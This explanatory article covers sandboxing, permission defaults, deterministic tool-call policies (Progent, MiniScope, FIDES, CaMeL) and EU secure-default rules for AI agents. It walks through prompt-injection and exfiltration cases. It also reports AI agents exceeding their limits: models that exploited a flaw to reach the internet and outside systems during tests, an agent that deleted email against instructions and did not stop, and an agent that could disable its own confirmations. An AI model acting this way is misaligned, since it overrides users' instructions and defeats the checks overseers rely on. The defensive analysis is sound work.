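Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. With that reduction, someone who used to see 200 prompts a day would see 32. At the speed Hossain and colleagues measured, answering them would take about nine minutes a day instead of 54.

The figure measures convenience, and Anthropic doesn't say how it calculated the reduction or how many attacks the sandbox stopped. But fewer prompts may also make people safer, because the remaining ones are more likely to concern something unusual, such as a connection to a new address. The comparison was with a version of Claude Code that asked before most commands. Now that auto mode is the default, most users already see few prompts, so they have less reason to turn the sandbox on.

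They would have to turn it on themselves, because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Three other coding tools start with one:

| Tool | Sandbox on by default | Where commands can write | Network access at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | Project and temporary folders, once turned on | None until someone approves an address |
| Codex (June 2026) | Yes | Project and temporary folders | Off |
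| Cursor (May 2026) | Yes | Project folder | Restricted |
| Zed | Yes | Project folders, except version-control data | None until the user approves it |

The details for Codex come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and those for Cursor come from Cursor's *Terminal*. By default, Cursor sandboxes the agent's commands but leaves Workspace Trust off, so a malicious project can act before the agent runs any command.

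Turning on the sandbox doesn't guarantee that commands will run inside it. If a required component is missing, or the user runs Claude Code directly on Windows, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop instead. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle, it should stop. Anthropic presumably prefers a tool that works to one that refuses to start, but a user who has asked for a sandbox has already chosen the one that refuses to start.

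Claude Code can retry a failed command outside the sandbox. In manual mode the user normally has to approve the retry, but an allow rule for the command approves it automatically. Many users have written broad rules to avoid prompts, and may not realise that these rules also let commands leave the sandbox. A stricter setting turns these retries off.

### What the sandbox leaves outside

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages run outside it, as do local MCP servers and the small programs that Claude Code starts at set moments. Hiding a folder from sandboxed commands therefore doesn't hide it from the file-reading tool, and the sandbox's list of allowed addresses doesn't restrict the web-fetching tool.

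Separate permission rules govern these tools, but Claude Code enforces them itself. The operating system would let the same process open any file the user can open, so a mistake in Claude Code's checks could expose any of those files. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness in all four open-source agents they tested. Each agent controlled file access at the same privilege level as it processed incoming text, whereas operating systems separate the two.

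MCP servers are a bigger gap. The malicious server in Utevsky's TrustFall demonstration would run with the user's full access even with the command sandbox on. Zed's sandbox is similarly limited, covering the terminal and the web-fetching tool. Other tools rely on permissions and on the user's trust in the project.

A user can put everything behind one boundary by running the whole agent inside a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic says the sandbox for commands isn't enough by itself for fully unattended runs. Its desktop agent, Claude Cowork, runs code in a virtual machine that originally contained the entire agent and had access only to the folder the user had selected. Anthropic later moved the part that chooses the agent's actions onto the user's computer to make the product more reliable, but still runs the code in the virtual machine. InfoQ reports that Cowork has the stronger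 boundary because its intended users are less able to judge shell commands. That is a sensible way to set a default, because approval prompts protect these users the least.

### Start the browser signed out

For an assistant in a browser, saved logins matter more than files. An assistant that starts signed out can still compare flights, read hotel reviews and check opening hours. If a page contains a planted instruction, the assistant may give bad advice, but it can't read the user's email. Brave's attack on Comet needed a one-time code from the user's email, which a signed-out Comet could not have fetched.

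Booking a flight usually requires an account eventually. A separate browser profile, with its own saved logins and history, lets the traveller sign in to the airline without also giving the assistant access to bank and work accounts. The profile takes a few minutes to set up, and the traveller has to remember not to sign in to other accounts there for convenience. A vendor could create the profile automatically, with no saved logins by default.

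Access can also vary by site. In December 2025 Google limited which sites the agent in Chrome may read and which it may act on. Reading and acting need separate limits because an assistant often has to read far more sites than it acts on. For the Lisbon trip, it might read a dozen hotel and review sites but click and type only on the two where the traveller is booking. If it may act only on those two, a hidden instruction in a review could still influence the choice of hotel, but it couldn't make the assistant post the traveller's details on the review site.

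Permission to access a site doesn't make everything on it safe. A shop's page may include reviews by strangers, and a webmail site shows messages from anyone. Permission should therefore be limited to a purpose, such as reading prices, wherever the software can enforce that limit.

By default, Codex searches an index of pages that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions but still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. The index should also make it harder for an attacker to smuggle a secret out in a web address, because the search doesn't contact the attacker's site. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI requires web results to come from this index. Because the pages aren't live, the index would suit a programmer looking up documentation better than a traveller who needs today's fares.

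A separate profile gives little protection if the assistant can read the everyday profile's files. Browsers store logins in an ordinary folder, and an agent that runs commands may be able to copy it. Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* describes an undocumented change in macOS 27, the latest version, that blocks the Terminal app from Firefox's profile folder. The protection covers only a hand-picked set of apps, so it may not protect another browser or a password manager.

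### Let the assistant use a password without seeing it

Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's reason for keeping credentials away from an agent: "if credentials never enter the sandbox, they can't be exfiltrated". The agent may still need to do things that require a password, so another program has to supply it.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the real password for GitHub, where developers store and share code, outside the agent's sandbox. The agent gets a limited credential that works only with a proxy, which also runs outside the sandbox. When the agent tries to upload code, the proxy checks the credential and the destination, including which branch of the project the agent wants to change, and then adds the real password. A malicious script that steals the limited credential can't use it to log in to GitHub from elsewhere.

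During setup, OpenAI's cloud version of Codex lets programs use the network and the secrets they need to install a project's components. It then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off the network before the agent starts work. This approach is simple and strict, but it doesn't work if the agent needs a password halfway through. For such cases, Claude Code's local sandbox has an optional feature that gives commands a meaningless placeholder instead of the real password. A proxy replaces the placeholder with the password only in requests to approved addresses.

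Neither proxy prevents an agent from misusing the access it has been given. An agent can still upload bad code to the permitted branch even if it can't steal the GitHub password. Once an assistant is signed in to an airline account, it can cancel the traveller's flight without ever seeing the password. It is therefore safer to start with read-only access where a service offers it, and to request permission to make changes only when the task requires it.

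### Apple narrows access to the Mac

Full Disk Access is a Mac permission that bypasses most of the system's privacy protections so that backup programs can copy everything. In October 2026, Apple warned developers that people who granted it might not realise how much of their mail, files and browsing history some apps could then see. *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple expected the danger to grow as AI agents became more capable and autonomous. When an app handles messages, the permission also exposes the people the user corresponds with, who haven't agreed to it.

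*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple divided a broad permission for controlling the computer into two. The change appeared in November in macOS 27.3 beta 2. The system now encourages users to limit an app to the folders or other apps it needs, and users can make the app ask every time. An indicator appears in the menu bar whenever an app uses system-level control.

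Some early testers dislike the indicator because they can't dismiss it. One called it "super annoying" for apps they had already approved, such as those that arrange windows. This is a security problem as well as an annoyance, because an indicator that is nearly always on won't help anyone notice that an assistant has started controlling another app.

The new controls affect only new requests, so an assistant that already has broad access keeps it. Developers of backup and assistive apps can also apply to keep the old behaviour for new installations. That is reasonable, since a backup program limited to two folders isn't much use, but it makes Apple responsible for deciding which apps qualify.

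Apple went further with a related default. When an app tries to read another developer's app data, macOS 27 no longer shows a prompt. It refuses, and users have to allow access in the privacy settings, according to Apple's release notes, quoted in Crosley's *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*. Microsoft did much the same with Office macros when it removed the "Enable content" button but left another way to allow them.

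### AI companies cut off their own models

In July 2026, OpenAI said its models had breached Hugging Face during a security evaluation after exploiting a flaw to get internet access. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had reached three organisations' systems during security tests through an unintended internet connection. Pogorelec notes that both companies said the tests ran without some of the safeguards in their products. These cases therefore don't show how often the products would do the same.

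Both companies responded by removing access. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without it. These companies know their models better than anyone and can monitor them closely, but still chose not to rely on the models' judgement or on monitoring alone. Ordinary users probably need a hard limit too.

The comparison is imperfect because a company can often test a model on copies of websites, while an assistant needs the real website to book a flight. The July cases also show that a flaw in the software that enforces a limit can let a model get past it. OpenAI's models weren't supposed to have internet access, but they found a flaw that gave it to them.

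### What hard limits cost

Sandboxes can break ordinary work. Cursor's *Agent sandboxing* explains that many commands need unexpected privileges even to build or test a project, and a naive sandbox would block them. In Claude Code's sandbox, Docker, a widely used tool for running programs in containers, doesn't work. Most database programs can't connect even to an approved address, because they can't use its proxy. On a Mac, some tools for managing cloud services can also fail.

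The usual fix is to run the troublesome command outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. This can remove more protection than the user intends. If the exempt command runs a script in the project folder, the agent can rewrite the script and then run it without any limits. Codex's network setting can also remove more protection than intended. Network access is off by default, but turning it on gives the agent unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a second feature that limits which addresses it can reach.

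Someone also has to set up the sandbox. To run all of Claude Code in Anthropic's separate sandbox program, a user has to list the folders it may change and the addresses it needs, including those for signing in and reaching the model. If the settings file is missing, the program starts with network access blocked, and the user discovers the problem when something fails. Blocking access is the right choice for safety, but many people would give up at this point. A vendor can do the setup once for everybody, which is a strong reason to make it part of the default.

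An assistant that can reach only approved network addresses can still leak data through them. According to InfoQ, an outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make Cowork upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox had to allow Anthropic's address because the agent needed it to work, but the same address accepts file uploads from any customer. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the credential issued for the current session, so the agent can no longer upload to somebody else's account.

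A short list of allowed addresses makes data theft harder, but data can still get out if one of the sites lets users upload or send it, as many useful sites do. GitHub lets anyone create a project and upload files to it. An airline's website might let customers email an itinerary with a personal message, which could contain a passport number. Claude Code's proxy also allows or blocks connections based on the site name a program gives, without inspecting the encrypted traffic, so a malicious program may be able to reach a different site.

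### The Lisbon trip, one step at a time

Some tools already start with narrow access and widen it as the work requires. Depending on the setup, Codex may only be able to read until the user trusts a folder. In auto mode, Claude Code's sandbox can allow connections to an address until a single command ends. Zed's agent can ask for temporary extra access, and Zed shows the user the request and the agent's reason. That reason may be wrong if a planted instruction has misled the agent, so the user should decide mainly from the access requested. The agent can never ask to change the project's version-control data, because it could then plant scripts that run outside the sandbox.

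A travel assistant could work in the same way. The table shows one possible design, which nobody has tested:

| Step | What the assistant can now reach | What unlocks it | When access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Public web pages, signed out | Nothing | – |
| Read the invitation | Anna's email only | The traveller opens the assistant from that email | When it has extracted the dates and the hotel |
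| Check for clashes | Free and busy times on those dates | The traveller accepts the plan | When it has checked them |
| Reserve a flight | The airline account, in a separate profile | The traveller chooses a flight | When the ticket arrives |
| Enter passport details | The passport number, for the airline only | The traveller approves this one use | When it submits the form |
| Pay for the flight | One payment of the amount shown | The traveller approves the payee and total | After the payment |
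| Reserve the hotel | The hotel's booking page, with the traveller's name and dates | The traveller chooses a room | When the hotel confirms |
| Pay for the hotel | One payment of the amount shown | The traveller approves the payee and total | After the payment |

Of the eight rows, only the passport needs an extra prompt. The traveller already has to point to the email, accept a plan, and choose a flight and a room, so the software can treat each of those choices as the grant. Any design should ask the traveller to confirm the two payments.

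This resembles Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem, in which naming a file also gives the program permission to use it. The traveller selects the message by opening the assistant from Anna's email, so the assistant doesn't need to open the rest of the mailbox.

The order of the steps also helps, because by the time the assistant can use the airline account, it no longer has Anna's email open, only the dates and the name of the hotel. An instruction hidden in the email could still have changed those details, but the traveller would have a chance to notice when accepting the plan and choosing the flight. The software should also remove the email's text from what the model reads at later steps, or the hidden instruction could still take effect there.

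At each step the assistant has fewer parts of the lethal trifecta, but it can't always avoid having all three. When it enters the passport number, it is reading the airline's page while holding private data and a way to send it. At that point, the limit on where the number may go has to prevent it from being sent anywhere else.

Fixed steps suit a flight booking because a vendor can predict most of them. A request such as "sort out my week" has no obvious sequence, so the software would have to work out permissions for each task as it arose. Even during a flight booking, the airline may unexpectedly send the traveller to the bank's website to verify the card. The assistant should then stop and let the traveller finish there, which takes a minute and keeps the bank login out of the assistant's reach.

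## Can rules enforced outside the model set permissions for each task?

Yan recounts that Summer Yue told her OpenClaw agent to confirm first, but it began deleting her email anyway and kept going when she told it to stop. Both instructions were text for the model to read, and no software outside the model enforced them.

Security advice written into such agents has the same weakness. Pirch and colleagues explain that OpenClaw and similar agents keep this advice in text files that become part of the model's input. The advice influences what the model does, but later text can override it. As a rule of thumb, Microsoft suggests that designers assume a model's mistake or a planted instruction can make an agent do anything its user could ask it to do.

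A rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model doesn't have this weakness. Researchers call this deterministic enforcement, because the same rule always produces the same result for the same action. Sandboxes already work this way, but they can't distinguish an email to Anna from an email to a stranger when both go through the same mail service. Researchers have therefore tried to set limits on tools, accounts and data for each task.

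### Progent checks every tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, put a check between the agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the details of the call. For the Lisbon trip, one rule might be:

```
ALLOW send_email
WHEN recipient = "reservations@hotel.example"
OTHERWISE refuse, and tell the agent why
```

Suppose the agent calls `send_email` with the hotel's address and a note about a late arrival. The tool and the recipient both match the rule, so the email goes out. Then a planted instruction on a web page leads the agent to call `send_email` with a stranger's address and a passport scan. The recipient doesn't match, so Progent blocks the call. The agent gets an error message and can carry on with the booking.

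Progent would also block a call to `delete_email`, because no rule mentions that tool and Progent blocks any call the rules don't allow. This is Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default. If one rule allows a call and another forbids it, Progent blocks the call.

Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a model writes them from the user's request, before it has seen anything an attacker could have planted. The rules may have to change as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The agent then finds that it must summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, which requires three more tools. Once it looks up the user's Slack name, the rules can limit messages to that name.

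Progent handles the two changes differently. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ are a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that they allow nothing the old rules refused. A program called an SMT solver checks this by logic, without an AI model. Progent applies narrowings automatically, but anything else is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. If one of the recent emails contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model might be fooled into adding a rule that allows it. The solver would still identify the new rule as an expansion.

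Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without a defence. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

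In these tests Progent accepted every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. Nothing acted on the solver's findings, so the solver can't explain the low figures. Most of the benefit came from the first set of rules. When Progent kept those rules fixed throughout each AgentDojo task, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would not have to review updates very often. But the researchers assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments without limiting who could receive them.

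Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues excluded two AgentDojo attacks from their evaluation because they persuade the agent to choose a different hotel, which permission to book hotels already allows.

Progent would have protected Yue's messages if the rules hadn't allowed deletion. But if a user asks for a tidier inbox, the model that writes the rules has to guess whether that includes deleting messages.

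### MiniScope finds the smallest set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits what an agent can do with a connected account. When somebody connects Gmail to an assistant through OAuth, Google grants the assistant one or more "scopes", each covering a group of operations. Gmail has ten scopes for 79 operations. The groups overlap, so the narrowest combination isn't always obvious. In Google Calendar, for example, a program can get permission for 24 of the 37 operations in more than one way.

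MiniScope takes the agent's plan, lists the operations it needs, and looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers them all. In the researchers' version, a scope costs one point for each operation it allows. If xₛ is 1 when MiniScope chooses scope *s* and 0 when it doesn't, the problem is to

minimise Σₛ cost(s) × xₛ

while making sure that at least one chosen scope covers each operation in the plan.

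Suppose the assistant has to read the traveller's events and look up the calendar's time zone. The scopes below are invented:

| Scope (illustrative) | Cost | Reads events | Reads time zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 3 | Yes | No |
| Settings | 3 | No | Yes |
| Basic reading | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Full access | 12 | Yes | Yes |

Picking the narrowest scope for each operation separately would give "Events" and "Settings", with a total score of 6. MiniScope would choose "Basic reading", which has a lower score of 4. "Full access" would also work, but it would let the assistant delete the calendar.

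MiniScope then prompts the user to allow the chosen scopes once, for the session, or always, or to refuse them. A separate program holds the real credentials and checks every call, so the agent can't use the account in any other way. Suppose the user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the email afterwards. To follow it, the agent would need permission to delete, so the user would see a request for full access to Gmail.

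MiniScope still relies on the user to notice when a permission prompt is odd. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of the user's requests led to a prompt, depending on how cautious the user was. MiniScope also can't stop an attack that stays within a scope the user has granted. An agent with permission to send email can send it to anyone, whereas a Progent rule can limit the recipient.

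Counting operations is a crude measure of risk because permission to delete a calendar counts the same as permission to read its name. A developer can give dangerous operations more weight, but which set counts as smallest then depends on the developer's judgement. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is only one best set. Two sets with the same total weight could expose quite different things.

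Zhu and colleagues measured how small the permission sets were, how long MiniScope took and how often it asked the user, but not how many attacks it blocked or how many tasks the agent completed. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and two open models did so 20–34% of the time. These scores treated MiniScope's own answers as correct, so it couldn't do worse than the models. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took.

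The researchers also used MiniScope to check the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered at the time, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when scopes covering 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although OpenAI advertised the connector as read-only. Claude's Gmail connector requested no more than it needed, but its Google Drive connector requested scopes covering 45 operations instead of 27. Users who accepted the standard permissions for any of the six connectors granted access that the product didn't use, but that an attacker with a stolen access token might have been able to use. The companies may have changed these connectors since 2025.

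### FIDES and CaMeL follow the data

Whether an action is safe can depend on who asked for it. Sending a summary to the manager is fine if the user requested it, but not if the instruction came from a stranger's email. A Progent rule or an OAuth scope can't distinguish these cases, but FIDES and CaMeL can because they track where data came from.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system they built at Microsoft. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one showing whether its source is trusted and one showing who may read it. Anything made partly from untrusted data is labeled untrusted, and anything made from two documents is open only to people who may read both. If Anna, Ben and Carla may read one report, and Ben, Carla and David may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of the two.

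Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the latest email and send the summary to their manager. The email contains a hidden instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to a stranger.

1. The assistant fetches the email. FIDES labels the text untrusted and stores it under a name, such as EMAIL. The model that plans the task sees only the name.
2. The planning model asks a second model to summarise EMAIL. The second model reads the hidden instruction and might be misled by it, but it has no tools and can't send anything.
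3. FIDES stores the result as SUMMARY, labels it untrusted as well, and doesn't show it to the planning model.
4. The planning model asks to send SUMMARY to the manager. It chose this action and this recipient from the user's request alone, so FIDES allows the call and inserts the text.

The hidden instruction might corrupt the summary, but it can't change who receives the summary. If the planning model had read the email directly, FIDES would have treated the model's later decisions as untrusted and blocked it from sending the message.

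Some tasks require the planning model to learn something from the email. For example, the user might ask the assistant to add a meeting to the calendar if Anna has requested one. The second model can be restricted to answering "yes" or "no", so it can't pass a hidden instruction to the planning model. An attacker could still cause a false "yes", which would add an unwanted entry to the calendar.

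CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is stricter. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. Separate software runs the program, records the source and permitted readers of each value, and checks a policy before every tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL would therefore struggle with a to-do list that it has to read before it can plan. FIDES does let the planning model open untrusted data, but the model then loses some later actions. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to guarantee in advance where data will go.

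Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand, they counted 152 successful attacks on an unprotected agent and none on FIDES with its policy checks. The protection reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent could complete:

| Tasks completed when there was no attack | No protection | Simple agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
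|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Workplace chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The simple agent reads everything directly, so it soon loses permission to do anything sensitive. FIDES usually does better because it keeps untrusted text away from the planning model. The travel tasks were an exception because the policy allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text. The simple agent therefore kept access to those tools, while with FIDES, GPT-4o often mishandled the stored names. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Many of the banking failures were intentional, since those tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is designed to prevent.

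The perfect score against attacks depends partly on how the researchers labelled the data. They marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. A vendor wouldn't know in advance which fields attacks would use, and could wrongly trust one that an attacker can write to.

Kolluri and colleagues report that defences of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES, have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they consider the usual comparison unfair, because the protected agent must finish without human help while the unprotected one can act without restriction. In a real product, the unprotected agent would have to ask the user before each sensitive action. When they counted these requests, even basic tracking reduced their number by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about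 the policy so that the model can avoid violating it. PRUDENTIA needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and completed up to 9% more tasks when no approvals were available.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to vouch for an email instead of approving each action that follows from it. If the email contains a to-do list with ten items, this replaces ten prompts with one, but the user also vouches for any hidden eleventh item. To catch it, the user would need to see the full text, including anything the sender tried to hide.

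The attack figures for Progent and FIDES come mainly from GPT-4o, and later models resist planted instructions better. When Shi and colleagues ran AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 0.5% with it. With the newest models, outside rules probably have even fewer attacks to stop. These models should also be better at completing tasks within the rules, as o1 was.

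Tracking the data might not have helped Yue, because no attacker was involved. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a model can misread its user even when all the data is trusted.

### What 21 proposed systems leave out

Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set an agent's permissions. They included Progent, MiniScope and PRUDENTIA, but left out CaMeL and FIDES because those two each set one policy for a whole product.

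Twelve of the proposals kept the user's effort low, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from the request. Eleven based their rules on formal methods, which give each rule an exact meaning that software can analyse. Twelve enforced the rules deterministically. None did all three. PRUDENTIA came close, but Michael and Roesner thought it relied too much on asking the user. Five proposals combined low effort with deterministic enforcement, and two combined low effort with formal rules.

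They classified Progent as a system in which users write the rules. But in Shi and colleagues' tests, a model wrote the rules, so that version arguably meets all three aims, though it can't guarantee that the rules are right.

Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two of the six, including MiniScope, allow this only between sessions. That would be little use to someone who, like Yue, needs to withdraw permission while the agent is deleting messages. Most of the commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested did better, letting users change at least some permissions.

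None of the proposals included a proof that the enforcing software works correctly. Michael and Roesner think such a proof would be worth the effort, because this software is a small part of an agent and everything else depends on it.

### Who should write the default rules?

A vendor's default rules can't take account of each task, so they may be too strict or too loose. The passport rule, for example, would be too strict for a traveller who books through a small agency. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that agents are valuable because they are flexible, which tempts developers to give them many tools and credentials at the start. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) examined common toolkits for building agents, which by default let a developer choose an agent's tools but don't check whether each call is authorised. An agent with a payment tool could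 then pay anyone unless the developer added a check.

Users know better what they want, but when Yan's participants wrote their own rules, they mostly chose "ask" and then approved most of the overreaching requests.

A model can write new rules for every request without tiring, but it can get them wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, even the best models failed to choose the smallest sufficient set of permissions at least 17% of the time. Most of their errors gave the agent too much access rather than too little, so the task would still work and the user might never notice. When Shi and colleagues used different models to write Progent's rules, the attack success rate ranged from 1% to just under 5%.

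The request can also be unclear, or an attacker may influence it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt may ask for broader permissions than the user intended. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that Progent's updates could loosen the rules if a tool returns text with planted instructions. The solver protects against this only if a person or a setting rejects the looser rules.

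These weaknesses are a reason to divide the work. The vendor could write a few bans that suit nearly everyone, such as never emailing stored passwords. Within those bans, a model could write narrow rules for each task, and the user would decide only whether to expand a task's permissions. Progent already supports most of this. It can apply general rules before a task's rules, and the task's rules can't undo a general ban. An employer could add its own bans between the vendor's bans and the task's rules.

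For the Lisbon trip, the model might allow emails to the hotel and payments to the airline up to the price of the chosen flight. If the hotel then asked for a deposit, the software would ask the traveller about that one payment. For an inbox, the vendor could ban permanent deletion during automated tasks, so that if the model guessed wrong about what "tidy" means, messages would only go in the bin.

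Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with ordinary users. They might approve expansions as readily as Yan's participants approved overreach, although they would see fewer of them. Approving every expansion did little harm in the AgentDojo tests, but the researchers tried only three attack methods designed specifically to make the model loosen its rules.

### What is available in late 2026?

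Of the four systems, FIDES has come closest to everyday use. Microsoft released it on 20 May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) reports that most agents in use rely on a defensive prompt or a homemade list of allowed actions, and that both can fail without anyone noticing. FIDES helps people only if their agent's developers build it in and label the data sensibly.

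Progent, MiniScope and CaMeL still appear to be research software. Shi and colleagues have published Progent's code, and a technically confident user can place it between an existing agent and its tools without changing the agent. Used this way, it can't check tools built into the agent. Michael and Roesner saw little sign of formal rules in the five commercial agents they tested, though they couldn't inspect the agents' internal workings.

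Simpler rules are already common in coding tools. Yan notes that Claude Code enforces allow, ask and deny rules for particular tools, commands, folders and websites, and that Codex combines fixed policies with its sandbox. A user or administrator can make these rules quite strict, but they don't adapt to each task. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, the MCP standard recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more as needed. This is only a recommendation, so a service can still request every scope at the start.

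## Who can require safer defaults, and how can a product's defaults be tested?

Vendors can ignore the MCP standard's advice to start with minimal scopes. From 11 December 2027, those that sell software in the European Union will have less freedom over their defaults. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847) requires products to "be made available on the market with a secure by default configuration", including "the possibility to reset the product to its original state". The Act applies to hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to a device or network, so it covers nearly any AI assistant they install.

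### What the duty leaves open

The clause has one exception, which lets a manufacturer and a business customer agree on a different configuration for a tailor-made product. A standard product with a few adjustments for one customer doesn't count as tailor-made.

The duty also applies only "where applicable" and on the basis of the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so each company makes the first judgment about what "secure" means. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July, describes a limit on this freedom. A company has to judge risks against the level of security the Act requires, without considering its costs, commercial strategy or own tolerance for risk. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change what the product does. The guidance isn't binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission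 publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

A reset would help someone who has clicked "Allow Always" many times and can't remember what they allowed. But restoring the original settings doesn't necessarily disconnect a mailbox from a cloud assistant or delete what the assistant has remembered. The Act separately requires that users be able to permanently remove all their data and settings, which would partly solve this problem.

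Some of the Act's other requirements would also bear on the cases in earlier sections. No authority can enforce them yet, so the matches below are guesses:

| Requirement | Case where it might have mattered |
|---|---|
| Protect the configuration from changes the user hasn't authorised | GitHub Copilot's agent could turn off its own confirmations |
| Process only the data the product's purpose requires | Six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested more access than they needed |
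| Limit the attack surface | Comet could use signed-in accounts while summarising a page |

Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the invented example from the second section, a permissive default was worth $480,000 a year to the vendor. A one-in-20 chance each year of a €15 million fine would cost the vendor an average of €750,000 a year, more than the default was worth. But authorities have to consider a company's size and would be unlikely to fine a small vendor the maximum.

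One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products once they learn that attackers are exploiting them. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, with no exemption for weaknesses the manufacturer intended. If attackers began to exploit a trust dialog like the one in TrustFall, the vendor might have to report it even if the vendor considered the dialog to be working as designed.

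Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them later. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an update can count as a substantial modification if it creates risks that the original assessment didn't foresee, for example by changing where data flows. Adding an agent to a browser in 2028 could well meet that test. But Orrick notes that the maker of an older product wouldn't have to bring the whole product into compliance, so a permissive default elsewhere in the browser might remain.

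### How far does the Act reach into the cloud?

Muse runs mostly on Meta's servers. The Act covers remote processing if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer developed the software or is responsible for it. Muse's Mac app could do little without Meta's servers, so the Act probably covers both the app and the processing on those servers. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Act generally doesn't cover remote software that people use only in a browser, unless it supports a product that the Act covers.

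| How people get the assistant | Does the Act probably cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI browser, browser extension or coding tool that they install | Yes |
| Phone or desktop app with the agent on the maker's servers | Yes, including the servers |
| Installed app that relies on another company's model | The app yes, the model service perhaps not |
| Website only | No |
| Free open-source agent that earns nobody any money | Not the main duties |

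This line has little to do with risk, because an assistant on a website can hold the same emails and book the same flights as one in an app. A separate EU directive covers the security of medium-sized and larger cloud providers, but the Cyber Resilience Act imposes the duty to ship a secure default configuration. The last row matters because open-source agents such as OpenClaw can have very permissive defaults. The full duties would apply to OpenClaw if somebody charged for it or used it to make money from other services.

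EU law also has no category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act doesn't define the term. The Cyber Resilience Act's list of "important" products, which need stricter checks, includes browsers and smart-home assistants, but not coding agents or personal assistants in general. Containing a browser doesn't by itself put an assistant on the list.

Technical standards will supply more detail. In August, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published 17 draft standards for particular kinds of product, several of which require secure defaults, according to *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026). Poireault expected final versions by December. Manufacturers don't have to use the standards, but following one is a recognised way to show compliance. ETSI's draft for browsers, *Cybersecurity requirements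 for browsers* (2026), has six requirements on default configuration and a set of tests for resetting the product.

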